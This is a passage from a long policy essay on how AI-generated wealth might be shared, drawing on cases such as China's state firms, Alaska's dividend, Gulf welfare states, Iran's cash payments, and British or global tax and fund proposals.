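The Swiss voted on redistributing their own wages when unemployment was low, and Hamburg residents voted on paying for a trial that few of them would have been in, so neither vote was about money from AI. With a dividend from AI shares, voters could imagine that someone else was paying. Still, these results are a reason not to treat a favourable poll as a forecast, especially when the government opposes the idea, as Switzerland's did.

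### China

China's government owns a larger share of its economy than the government of any large Western country. Thomas Piketty, Li Yang and Gabriel Zucman (2019) estimated that the public sector held about 30% of China's national wealth in 2015, including more than half of all company shares. Chinese citizens do not receive a large social dividend from this wealth, which suggests that public ownership does not naturally lead to one.

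Many people in China receive very little state support. In 2025 the national minimum for the basic pension paid to rural residents and townspeople without formal jobs was 143 yuan a month, or about $20. Local governments add to it, but a retired city employee still typically gets more than ten times as much. Household registration also ties many benefits to a person's place of origin, so a migrant who has worked in Shanghai for years may not get the same services as people registered there.

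One reason is that China's state companies keep most of their profits. From 1994 to 2007, they paid no dividends to the government. They now hand over part of their profits, but the budget that collects this money took in only about 0.5% of GDP in 2024. Officials have preferred to use state companies for investment, employment and strategic industries. Local governments pay for much of the welfare system, and for decades their leaders won promotion mainly by making the local economy grow.

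China's leaders also object to generous welfare in principle. In a 2021 essay on "common prosperity", Xi Jinping warned against a "welfarism" that supports lazy people. American conservatives make a similar argument against a UBI.

Selectorate theory explains some of this. China's leaders don't have to win elections, and people close to the state, such as officials and employees of state companies, have had better pensions than farmers. The theory also predicts that such governments will provide few public goods, but China has built railways, schools and power grids on an enormous scale and extended basic health insurance to about 95% of the population. Leaders who don't face elections may still fear unrest or want the country to become richer.

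Chinese policy on AI has so far aimed to protect jobs more than incomes. The State Council's August 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy called for officials to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. That December, authorities in Beijing publicised a labour arbitration case in which a company had dismissed a worker because AI could do his job. The arbitrators ruled that this was not a lawful reason to end his contract.

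Some Chinese economists want to go further. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued that AI increases the need for social protection that does not depend on a person's job. Liu Shijin, a former deputy head of a government research centre, has proposed moving more state-owned shares into the pension system to raise rural pensions. The government set a precedent in 2017, when it ordered many state companies to transfer 10% of the state's shares to pension funds. If China's leaders wanted something like a social dividend, they could therefore introduce it without taking property from anyone.

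### Conditions that recur

Two other cases help show what makes adoption more likely. In 1976 Alaskans voted by about two to one to put part of the state's oil revenue into a permanent fund, which paid its first dividend, of $1,000, in 1982. In March 2020 the US Senate voted 96 to 0 for a pandemic relief law that sent most adults up to $1,200.

| Case | Emergency | Visible windfall | Organised support | Result |
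|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, 1976–1982 | No | Oil | The governor and his allies | A fund and a yearly dividend |
| Sweden, 1976–1992 | Inflation and weak growth | No | Blue-collar unions | Small funds, later abolished |
| Switzerland, 2016 | No | No | A citizens' campaign | Rejected |
| United States, 2020 | Pandemic | No | Both parties | A one-off payment |
| South Korea, 2026 | No | Chip profits | A divided government | An investment fund without a dividend |

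An emergency makes it easier to pay everyone quickly, but the payments tend to end with the emergency. In South Korea, for example, Lee's government began giving every citizen vouchers worth at least 150,000 won (about $110) in July 2025, when the economy was weak. A year later, with far more money available, it chose a fund instead. If AI replaces workers gradually over many years, there may never be a time when both parties agree that everyone needs a payment.

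A windfall makes these policies easier to adopt because voters don't feel that the money is coming out of their wages. But other groups also want the money. In South Korea, they included workers, farmers, ministers who wanted new industries and an opposition that wanted to repay debt. As governor of Alaska, Jay Hammond paid residents directly from the state's fund so that they would defend it against politicians who wanted to spend it.

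Organised support seems to matter most when a policy takes something from powerful owners. Alaska's fund used revenue the state was already collecting, while Meidner wanted shares that belonged to other people. This suggests that a country is more likely to pay a dividend from existing taxes on AI companies than to take half their shares. It also suggests starting with payments that people notice, even if they are small.

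The state must also be able to find and pay people. The first American payments in 2020 arrived about two weeks after the law passed, because the tax authority already had many people's bank details. People who earned too little to have to file a tax return often waited longer. All the places in the table had capable governments, though, so administrative capacity cannot explain why their results differed.

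These lessons are tentative because the table has only five cases, while four conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 16 ways. Alaska also had only about 400,000 residents when it created its fund, which made its oil money unusually large per person. And these cases are well known because somebody made a dramatic proposal, so a fair test would include countries where the conditions were present and nothing happened. Britain in the early 1980s, for example, had a visible oil windfall, high unemployment, large unions and a competent tax office, but it created neither a national oil fund nor a dividend.

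## Whether governments would keep paying once they need few workers

A parliament can adopt a basic needs guarantee quickly, but people would have to rely on it for the rest of their lives. Some writers on AI fear that governments would lose their reasons to keep paying once machines did most of the work and generated most of the revenue.

### The argument from lost bargaining power

Ordinary people came to be served by their governments partly because governments needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists labour, taxes and military service as what states have needed from their citizens. A government that needs engineers builds schools, and one that needs soldiers has to keep their families reasonably content. Many British soldiers in the First World War could not vote, and in 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21. Ideas and campaigns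 also mattered, so the state's needs explain only part of the history.

The next premise is that if AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government's budget would no longer depend on whether its people were healthy, educated and employed. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on company profits are a small part of revenue in the average OECD country, while oil supplies roughly 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They think a rich country is in trouble if its sources of revenue start to resemble Saudi Arabia's.

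AI could also replace soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, with drones that would hold back only if someone instructed them to. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Armed police and soldiers were waiting but let them pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

People whom the government does not need have few ways to punish it. Their strikes would disrupt nothing, and they pay too little tax for a tax revolt to hurt. They could still vote, but Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to matter less if politicians rely on AI systems to give advice, draft laws and carry them out. A government could therefore withdraw the guarantee just when people had the least power to resist.

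Competition between countries could lead governments to stop paying even if nobody planned it. Drago and Laine argue that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a UBI could fall behind a rival that let its own companies spend the money on more compute.

The argument is easier to assess as a rough formula. A purely selfish government keeps supporting people as long as

*b* < *t* + *r*.

Here *b* is the yearly cost per person, *t* is the tax revenue the government would lose if people became too poor or ill to work, and *r* is the political harm it would suffer by stopping, such as a higher risk of losing office, valued in dollars. If *b* is $12,000, *t* is $15,000 and *r* is $5,000, the government pays. If automation cuts *t* to zero, the government stops paying unless *r* rises above $12,000.

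Automation reduces *t* directly, but it reduces *r* only if elections, courts and protests also lose their force. That is a much bigger claim, and most of the disagreement is about it. The formula also leaves out decency and habit. Drago and Laine concede that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia, though they expect incentives to outweigh this inertia in the long run. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho is more cautious, and his paper *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) treats the breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

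Abundance could also make governments more willing to keep paying, because a $12,000 payment is a small sacrifice for a government whose revenue has grown tenfold. Drago and Laine reply that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural limit.

### Why governments support pensioners

Trammell and Ho think the argument may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country already makes large payments to people whose labour earns little, including the old, the disabled and the destitute. They also explain how such payments can last even if taxpayers are selfish. Each rich person keeps paying tax because a legal system funded by the others' taxes would catch them if they evaded it and make them pay.

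But pensioners have advantages that an unemployed population might lack. About three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with under half of those aged 18 to 24. Many pensioners also have children who work and pay the taxes that fund pensions. Those children might otherwise have to support their parents themselves, and they expect pensions of their own. Under full automation, they would need support as much as their parents do.

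Poor families with children have less political influence than pensioners, and their benefits have kept their value less well. Social Security pensions have risen automatically with prices since 1975. The main federal grant for cash aid to poor families has stayed at about $16.5 billion a year since 1996, so inflation has roughly halved its value. Low earning power does not explain the difference, since most pensioners earn nothing.

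The comparison with pensioners suggests that people's votes do more than their usefulness to keep governments paying them, which supports Trammell and Ho's case. A cut to pensions angers perhaps a fifth of the population, while a cut to a guarantee that nearly everyone lived on would anger nearly everyone. If elections stopped being fair, though, the example of pensioners would give little reason to expect the payments to continue.

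### What oil money does to democracy

Oil states offer a way to test part of the argument, because their governments already get most of their revenue from oil rather than from their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and according to rentier state theory, these governments do not need to listen to their people because they do not need to tax them.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes several ways oil wealth could hinder democracy. Rulers can use oil money to keep taxes low and buy support, so that fewer people demand a say in government. They can also spend it on police and soldiers. And oil can make a country rich without creating the education and skilled jobs that help people organise in other countries.

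Ross tested the link between oil and democracy with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each state from 0 (least democratic) to 10 and compared the scores with the value of fuel exports five years earlier. After allowing for income, earlier democracy scores, the Muslim share of the population and OECD membership, he found that fuel exports worth 40% of GDP were associated with a score about 1.4 points lower. Other minerals had a similar effect, so the problem extended beyond oil and the Middle East.

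This method mostly compares different countries, and Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. When Ross compared each country with itself over time instead, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pursued this objection in 2011, using data going back to 1800. They found no sign that countries became less democratic as their own resource income rose. Of 53 states that relied on resources, they classed 45 as unaffected or better off.

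Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies took most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, and oil began to hinder democracy. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross also pointed out that the oil states Haber and Menaldo studied had become slightly more democratic, but countries without oil had improved much more.

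Their explanation gives supporters of publicly owned AI reason to worry, at least about dictatorships, because oil seems to have strengthened rulers once the state collected the profits itself.

Democracies have coped better with resource windfalls. In *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2011) studied changes in the world price of a country's main export, which few governments can influence. Windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies and almost none in the most entrenched dictatorships, but they made less secure dictatorships harsher. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti compared 12 countries with similar ones that had no oil shock. They found that oil usually harmed democracy in the long run, but not where democracy was already strong.

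The reverse also seems to hold. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* finds that 15 years after a country's oil output peaked, its democracy score was about nine percentage points above the earlier trend.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the resource curse is real but conditional, and that a country with strong democratic institutions before the AI money arrived would have a good chance of keeping them. But oil-rich Norway still needs its nurses, taxpayers and conscripts. No democracy has yet had an economy that could do without its population, so the evidence from oil is useful for predicting the effects of new revenue, but much less so for predicting what happens when people are no longer needed.

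### Who gets what in the Gulf

Oil states also differ greatly in how they treat the poor. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and the same ruler had governed each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed desperately poor. (*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, says that most people in oil states such as Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Oman.)

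Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to rulers' fear of losing power. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to overthrow them, and they used welfare to reduce its support. Looking worldwide, Eibl and Hertog found that secondary school enrolment in oil states that faced this kind of threat was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in oil states that did not. Separatist movements had no such effect, perhaps because better schools do little to satisfy people who want their own country.

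Saudi Arabia's king likewise announced more than $100 billion of new spending in early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world.

If rulers pay because they fear revolt, they may stop when AI surveillance makes revolt hopeless, as Drago and Laine predict. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare systems to outlast the threat that created them, because cutting benefits gives opponents a cause. The Gulf monarchies have kept their welfare systems for about fifty years, but they have always faced some risk of unrest.

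Gulf governments provide much more than a cash dividend. LSE (2023) lists subsidised energy, free schooling and health care, welfare payments and help with housing. The largest benefit is a government job, often one the state does not really need. In Bahrain, public wages took up 39.5% of government spending in 2021. Even this arrangement is weakening. DW reports that Gulf governments are now trimming public budgets and pushing citizens towards less secure private jobs.

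Gulf governments reserve most of this support for citizens. The six Gulf monarchies have about 30 million foreign residents, more than half of their population, according to Migration Information Source's *As the Gulf Region Seeks a Pivot*. The share ranges from 40% in Oman to 88% in Qatar. Under the *kafala* system, a foreign worker's right to stay depends on a local sponsor, usually the employer. Recent reforms have loosened these rules and added some insurance, but mainly for skilled workers. Siddiqui (2026) describes migrants facing wartime pay cuts and job losses, and asks Gulf governments to give some of them social security and more time to find new work. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates also have stateless residents, the *bidoon*, who are shut out of the privileges of citizenship, according to The Century Foundation's *A Realm without Rights*.

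The experience of the Gulf states doesn't fit well with the argument that people will lose government support once they lose their bargaining power as workers. Foreign workers do much of the work these economies depend on but receive little of the welfare, while citizens, whose work is needed less, receive most of it. Welfare there has depended more on citizenship than on how much the economy needs a person's work. But Gulf citizens have little say in how their countries are run, and a guarantee on the same terms would exclude millions of residents.

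### How Alaska's dividend shrank

Alaska is a democracy whose residents mostly work, and its dividend has still eroded. Under state law, 21% of the fund's net income over the past five years is available for distribution, and half of that should go to dividends. Ignoring small deductions, each person should receive

0.105 × (five years of net income) / (number of recipients).

If the fund earned $4.5 billion a year and 600,000 people qualified, each would get about $3,900.

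The legislature followed the formula until oil prices collapsed. Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax, so the collapse left it with a large deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, and residents received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature has to approve the dividend each year, regardless of the formula.

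Since 2018 the fund has also paid for a large part of ordinary public services, so the dividend competes with schools and roads for money. The dividend reached $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive, but was $1,000 in 2025, about a quarter of the governor's estimate under the formula. The 2025 payment matched the first one in dollars but bought less than a third as much.

For a long time Alaskans defended the dividend, as Governor Hammond had hoped. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters rejected using the fund's earnings to pay for government. But once the state ran short of money, legislators preferred smaller dividends to an income tax. That choice was hard on poor families, because $1,000 is a much larger share of their income, while an income tax would have fallen mostly on people who earned more.

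### How inflation ate Iran's payments

In December 2010 Iran raised the price of fuel and bread, which it had heavily subsidised, and began paying nearly everyone 455,000 rials (about $45) a month in compensation. The payments came to more than a quarter of a typical household's income.

The government never had to abolish the payment, because it did not raise it as prices rose. At an inflation rate *i*, a fixed payment loses half its value in

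ln 2 / ln(1 + *i*) years,

which is 35 years at 2% inflation but only about three at 25%. By 2022 Iranian prices had risen more than tenfold, and 455,000 rials was worth about $1.50 at the market exchange rate.

That May the government cut support for food imports and raised the payment to 3 or 4 million rials for most people. In January 2026, during large protests, it offered everyone about $7 a month in credit for food. As in Oman, the government became more generous when it had reason to fear unrest.

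### Safeguards against withdrawal

A government that makes a promise out of fear has little reason to keep it once the fear has passed. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) argues that such promises become credible only if they are built into institutions, such as the right to vote or constitutional social rights. This suggests setting up safeguards while workers still have bargaining power.

A constitutional right would have stopped Alaska's legislators from cutting the dividend in an ordinary budget. But while judges can order a government to pay, they cannot raise the money or build homes. South Africa's constitution includes a right of access to adequate housing, and in 2000 Irene Grootboom and her neighbours won a case under it. The court required the state to have a reasonable housing programme within its available resources, but did not give any of them a right to a house on demand. Grootboom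 was still waiting for a house when she died in 2008. A determined government can also get around such a right by amending the constitution or appointing friendlier judges.

Indexation keeps a payment from losing value because politicians neglect to raise it, as happened in Iran. If the law ties the amount to prices or incomes, politicians have to act openly to reduce it, and they sometimes do. Britain promises to raise its state pension by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%, but it suspended the link to earnings for 2022–23 because earnings growth was unusually high. Alaska's dividend formula is still law, but the state no longer follows it. Indexation therefore works best with a constitutional right that covers the formula as well as the payment.

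Shares in people's own names are harder for an ordinary legislature to take away than a yearly payment, but a desperate government could still seize them. Governments have seized personal assets quickly before. Argentina took over its citizens' private pension accounts in 2008, during a financial crisis, and promised state pensions in return. Two years later Hungary told people they would lose future state pension rights if they kept their private accounts, and nearly all of the three million holders gave them up. A government could also leave the shares alone and tax away the dividends.

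Trammell and Ho describe "kill switches" that would let citizens shut down machines if a government ignored voters and courts. Citizens would regain something like the power to strike, which has worked against a rentier state before. In late 1978, striking Iranian oil workers cut production by more than two thirds, which helped to bring down the shah a few months later. A strike would not have stopped production at fully automated wells.

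But one person among 340 million who switched off her share of the machines would hurt almost nobody but herself, so people would need to organise, perhaps under AI surveillance. The government could guard the machines, keep spare ones or disable the switches. Criminals and foreign enemies could also use the switches to cut off food or electricity. Drago and Laine would rather develop technology that keeps people economically useful, so that they keep the power to strike. That could delay the problem for years if automation is only partial, but nobody would have any work to withhold once it was complete.

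## What countries without large AI companies could do

Countries without a large AI company to tax or own will buy AI from abroad, mainly from the United States and China. If that AI replaces workers, wages and the taxes on them will fall at home, while much of the profit will be earned in another country.

### One job and one subscription

Suppose a British insurer pays £36,000 a year in total to employ a claims clerk. A third of that, roughly the average for rich countries, goes to the government in taxes on her work, and she takes home £24,000. The insurer then replaces her with a subscription to an American AI service and keeps the saving as profit, on which it pays 25% tax. The table shows who gets the £36,000 if the subscription is cheap and if it is expensive.

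| Who gets the money | Clerk | AI at £12,000 | AI at £30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, after tax | £24,000 | £0 | £0 |
| British government | £12,000 | £6,000 | £1,500 |
| Insurer's owners, after tax | £0 | £18,000 | £4,500 |
| American AI company | £0 | £12,000 | £30,000 |

At the lower price the government loses half its revenue, even before it pays the clerk any benefits. At the higher price most of the money also leaves the country. An American insurer that did the same would also reduce revenue from taxes on wages, but it would pay its subscription to a company whose staff and profits the US government can tax. If the clerk soon found another job at the same pay, Britain would gain at either price. Importing AI is therefore a problem mainly when displaced workers don't find good jobs.

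The Labour MP Kendall (2026) points out in *Prepare or decline* that the British economy may be particularly exposed because it is mostly services.

### A simulated economy with a foreign owner

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, compares a country that owns its AI with one that imports it. The model has 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world. Every payment one of them makes is received by another, so money cannot appear from nowhere. In the simulation, robots gradually take over routine work, and AI takes over office work.

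In the model, competition pushes the returns on robots and chips down to a normal level, because anyone can buy or rent similar machines. The owner of the AI model can still charge extra, and takes a quarter of the value that the office sector produces. This fee comes to about 13% of national output. (If hardware earned the income instead, as Growiec and colleagues expect under full automation, Britain would have a similar problem, because it imports most of its advanced chips.)

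One setting determines whether the owner lives at home, as in the United States, or abroad, as for Britain or the European Union. A fee paid to a domestic owner makes domestic shareholders richer, while a fee paid to a foreign owner leaves the country. In the main version, the foreign owner spends the fee on shares in the importing country's businesses and ends up with about 69% of that country's capital.

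Wealth is more equal in the importing country, but only because the people who got rich live elsewhere. Its Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same wealth and 1 if one person has everything, is about 0.54, compared with 0.60 in the country that owns the AI.

Wossnig then tries several taxes on the importing country.

| Policy | Revenue, share of output | Capital owned abroad |
|---|---|---|
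| No tax on AI or robots | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI activity in the country | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on the fee as it leaves, paid out equally to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

An ordinary tax on company profits raises almost nothing in this economy, because businesses deduct the fee as a cost. A wealth tax on residents misses the AI's owner, who is not a resident. Wossnig therefore recommends that Britain and the EU tax AI sales or the fees that go abroad. For the United States, where the owners are residents, Wossnig favours taxes on wealth, dividends and capital gains, together with competition policy. An American tax on AI companies might drive them abroad, but a British tax on sales in Britain would raise the same amount wherever the servers were.

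In a simpler version of the model without the foreign fee, simulated governments that promised everyone a UBI but taxed income at only 15% fell into debt that grew without limit, even when the state owned shares or ran a citizens' fund. Governments with a 30% income tax or a wealth tax stayed solvent. The wealth tax also reduced the Gini coefficient from 0.63 to about 0.15, compared with 0.58 under income tax and a UBI. Wossnig concedes that part of the first result follows from the model's assumption that the state can take over shares without affecting their price.

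The 69% figure needs even more caution. It assumes that the foreign owner reinvests the whole fee in the importing country. If the owner spends all of it on that country's exports instead, foreign ownership falls to zero, but the country has less capital and produces about a quarter less. The fee is also an assumption, since the leading AI developers have yet to earn steady profits. The model leaves out recessions, most of the benefit of cheaper goods, and retaliation by other governments. It also uses the same economy for both cases, so it omits the many other differences between the United States and Britain. The ranking of taxes is more believable than the amounts, because it follows from who owns the AI and what businesses can deduct.

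### Taxing AI where the customers are

Britain already has a tax that it could extend to AI. Since 2020, large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces have had to pay 2% of their revenue from British users. This is harder to avoid than a tax on profit, because revenue is harder to move abroad. But Google and Amazon responded by adding similar charges to the bills of their British advertisers and sellers.

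A levy on AI would raise little at first. If 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue comes from British customers, a 10% levy on those sales would raise about £440 million a year, or £6 per resident. In Wossnig's automated economy, a levy raises 3.7% of output. The same share of Britain's output today would be about £1,600 per resident. That would pay for the free services that Portes and colleagues proposed, which would cost 2.3% of GDP, but not for a UBI at the jobseeker's rate, which would cost 13%.

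AI companies could reduce the levy by recording British sales in a low-tax country. Wossnig calculates that a combination of taxes would raise 7.6% of output if the owner did not do this, and 5.3% if it did. Taxing the fee at the border would also be legally difficult, because Britain's tax treaty with the United States generally sets the rate on such fees at zero.

The larger obstacle is the US government, which regards digital taxes as discrimination against American companies and has threatened tariffs in response. Wossnig reports that by June 2026 Canada and India had dropped their taxes and Italy had agreed to reform its own. The EU, with about 450 million potential customers, could resist such pressure better than Britain could alone.

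### Buying shares abroad

A country without AI companies can buy shares in other countries' companies, as Norway's oil fund does. This avoids the quarrel over digital taxes, but the country has to pay the full market price. At Anthropic's offer price in November, a 5% stake would have cost about £56 billion, roughly £800 per British resident. The price already includes the profits investors expect, so a fund would earn more than an ordinary return only if AI companies did better than expected.

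The shares still make sense as insurance, because the fund would gain most if AI replaced workers and revenue from taxes on wages fell. But a small foreign shareholder has little control and depends on American law. If Congress passed the Sanders bill, a British fund would lose half its stake in each company, as American shareholders would, but only people in the United States would receive the payments.

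### Charging for power, land and data

Countries that import AI have some things that AI companies need. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when British public money, infrastructure or data helps to create private wealth. Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, wants to build it out of the government's existing AI fund. In a later article, *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall*, he lists scarce grid connections, planning permission and government contracts among the public's contributions.

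Grid connections give the British government bargaining power. Britain has at least 500 data centres, and Ofgem, the energy regulator, said in July that another 315 projects had applied to connect. Byrne reports that companies such as Microsoft have been offered dates as late as 2033. A company might willingly give the government some shares in exchange for connecting five years sooner.

The sums are modest, though. The government expects Britain to need six gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026). At around $50 billion per gigawatt, a common industry estimate that includes the chips, these data centres would cost $300 billion. If a dividend fund received a 5% stake in them and paid out 5% of its value each year, every resident would get about £8 a year. Demanding a much larger stake could send the data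 centres to Ireland or Norway, which can serve British customers almost as well.

The UK government has so far used its bargaining power for other purposes. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) sets tests on electricity bills, local investment, environmental standards, jobs and security. "Strategic" data centres that pass get help with planning and faster grid connections. They have to agree a plan for investment in the surrounding community, which may make them more welcome there but doesn't help displaced workers elsewhere in the country. In *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026), a Scottish campaigner uses that phrase to describe the covenant.

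An article on LabourList (2026) proposes a National Data Wealth Fund, which would license public data to companies in return for royalties, a share of revenue or equity. This could work for data that developers cannot get elsewhere, such as decades of medical records from a whole population. It would give Britain much less leverage over developers of general-purpose models, which already exist without that data. Lib Dem Voice's *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence* proposes asking AI companies for shares in return for access to national computing infrastructure, but the largest companies have far more computing power than Britain could offer them.

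### Building AI at home

Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund invests between £1 million and £10 million in each start-up and gives it free time on public supercomputers, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). In October the government promised another £60 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race* (Koopman, 2026) describes a separate package for AI hardware.

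The original £500 million equals about six hours of worldwide AI investment this year, based on a $1 trillion projection cited by the Congressional Research Service. Even if the enlarged fund grew tenfold, a 5% payout would give each resident about £4 a year. The fund is meant to help companies start, so it would be unfair to judge it as a welfare scheme, but it cannot pay for a basic needs guarantee.

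A company founded at home can also end up with foreign owners. Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. Darling (2026) found in *Who owns the future?* that Americans own more than a third of the companies backed by the British government's "flagship AI fund". If the government wants the profits to stay in Britain, it could make a veto over foreign takeovers a condition of investing.

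Importing countries could instead help make AI cheap. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends backing open-source developers in Europe and the Commonwealth instead of building a separate British system. Chinese companies already give away capable models, which limits what American companies can charge. In Wossnig's model, enough competition removes the foreign owner's fee without provoking retaliation, but leaves nothing to tax.

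Cheap AI would not fully replace the tax revenue lost from wages. If the insurer's subscription were free, its profit would rise by £36,000 and the government would collect £9,000 of that in tax, £3,000 less than it received when the clerk had a job. If competition made the insurer pass the saving on to customers, premiums would fall, but the government would collect even less from the insurer. A country that imports AI would therefore still need broader taxes on consumption or capital.

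### Why poor countries get nothing by default

A country can tax an AI company's sales only if the company has customers there. About 1.8 million people in the Philippines worked in call centres and other outsourced office jobs in 2024, mostly for foreign companies. Suppose an American bank pays $15,000 a year for a call-centre worker in Manila, then replaces her with a $3,000 AI subscription from a company in California. The Philippines loses her wage and the tax on it. The new payment goes from one American company to another, so the Philippine government has no sale, fee or data centre to tax.

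An American dividend would go to people in the United States and a Chinese one to people in China, so neither would help people in other countries. Either country could choose to share the money abroad, but rich countries' foreign aid has rarely exceeded 0.4% of their combined national income, and the United States cut its aid sharply in 2025.

Senator Sanders's fund might pay out $350 billion a year, which would come to about $43 a year for each person in the world. The same money could instead pay 1.3 billion people $0.75 a day, the amount GiveDirectly gave adults in rural Kenya. Poor countries may still benefit from free or cheap AI, as the experiments in Nairobi's clinics and Nigerian schools suggest, but the advice it gives would not replace lost income.

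### Sharing the gains worldwide

Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. In the proposal's example schedule, a company would give away nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of any profits above 10%.

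World output is about $120 trillion a year, so under the clause a company with $300 billion in profit would owe $1.8 billion, or 22 cents per person on Earth. A company with $3.6 trillion in profit would owe about $490 billion, or $60 per person. Companies might sign because the promise costs them almost nothing unless AI makes them richer than any company in history. It would therefore do nothing for people who lose their jobs before then.

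The promise would be a contract, so somebody would need the right to enforce it in court, possibly against the most powerful company in the world. The company could also move profits to a firm that had not signed, or its home government could tax them first. A company can also change a voluntary limit. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with the excess going to its nonprofit parent, but in 2025 it removed the cap and gave the nonprofit a large shareholding instead.

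The campaign group Equal Right proposes compulsory levies in *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*, arguing that people everywhere should share the returns from AI because they wrote the material that trained the models. Its proposed Global AI Commons Fund could collect 10% to 15% of each large AI developer's revenue above $1 billion, plus taxes on chips, data centres and companies that replace workers. At 15%, OpenAI and Anthropic together would currently pay about $17 billion a year, or $2 per person worldwide.

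Equal Right does not name a body that could make them pay. Only governments can collect taxes, and the United States and China would have to tax their own companies to benefit foreigners. The United States has been moving in the other direction. In February 2025 it walked out of United Nations talks on a tax treaty that many poorer countries wanted, and it later won its companies an exemption from the main global minimum tax rules.

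AI-owning states might agree if they needed something from other countries. The Netherlands makes machines essential for producing advanced chips, and India has more than a billion potential customers. But governments with such leverage would probably bargain for their own citizens first, and the poorest countries have little leverage.

In late 2025, the Marshall Islands began paying citizens about $800 a year from a trust fund built largely with American money. Equal Right cites the country as the first to legislate a national UBI paid from a sovereign wealth fund. The Marshall Islands had unusual leverage with the United States, which tested 67 nuclear weapons there and still relies on the islands for a missile range.
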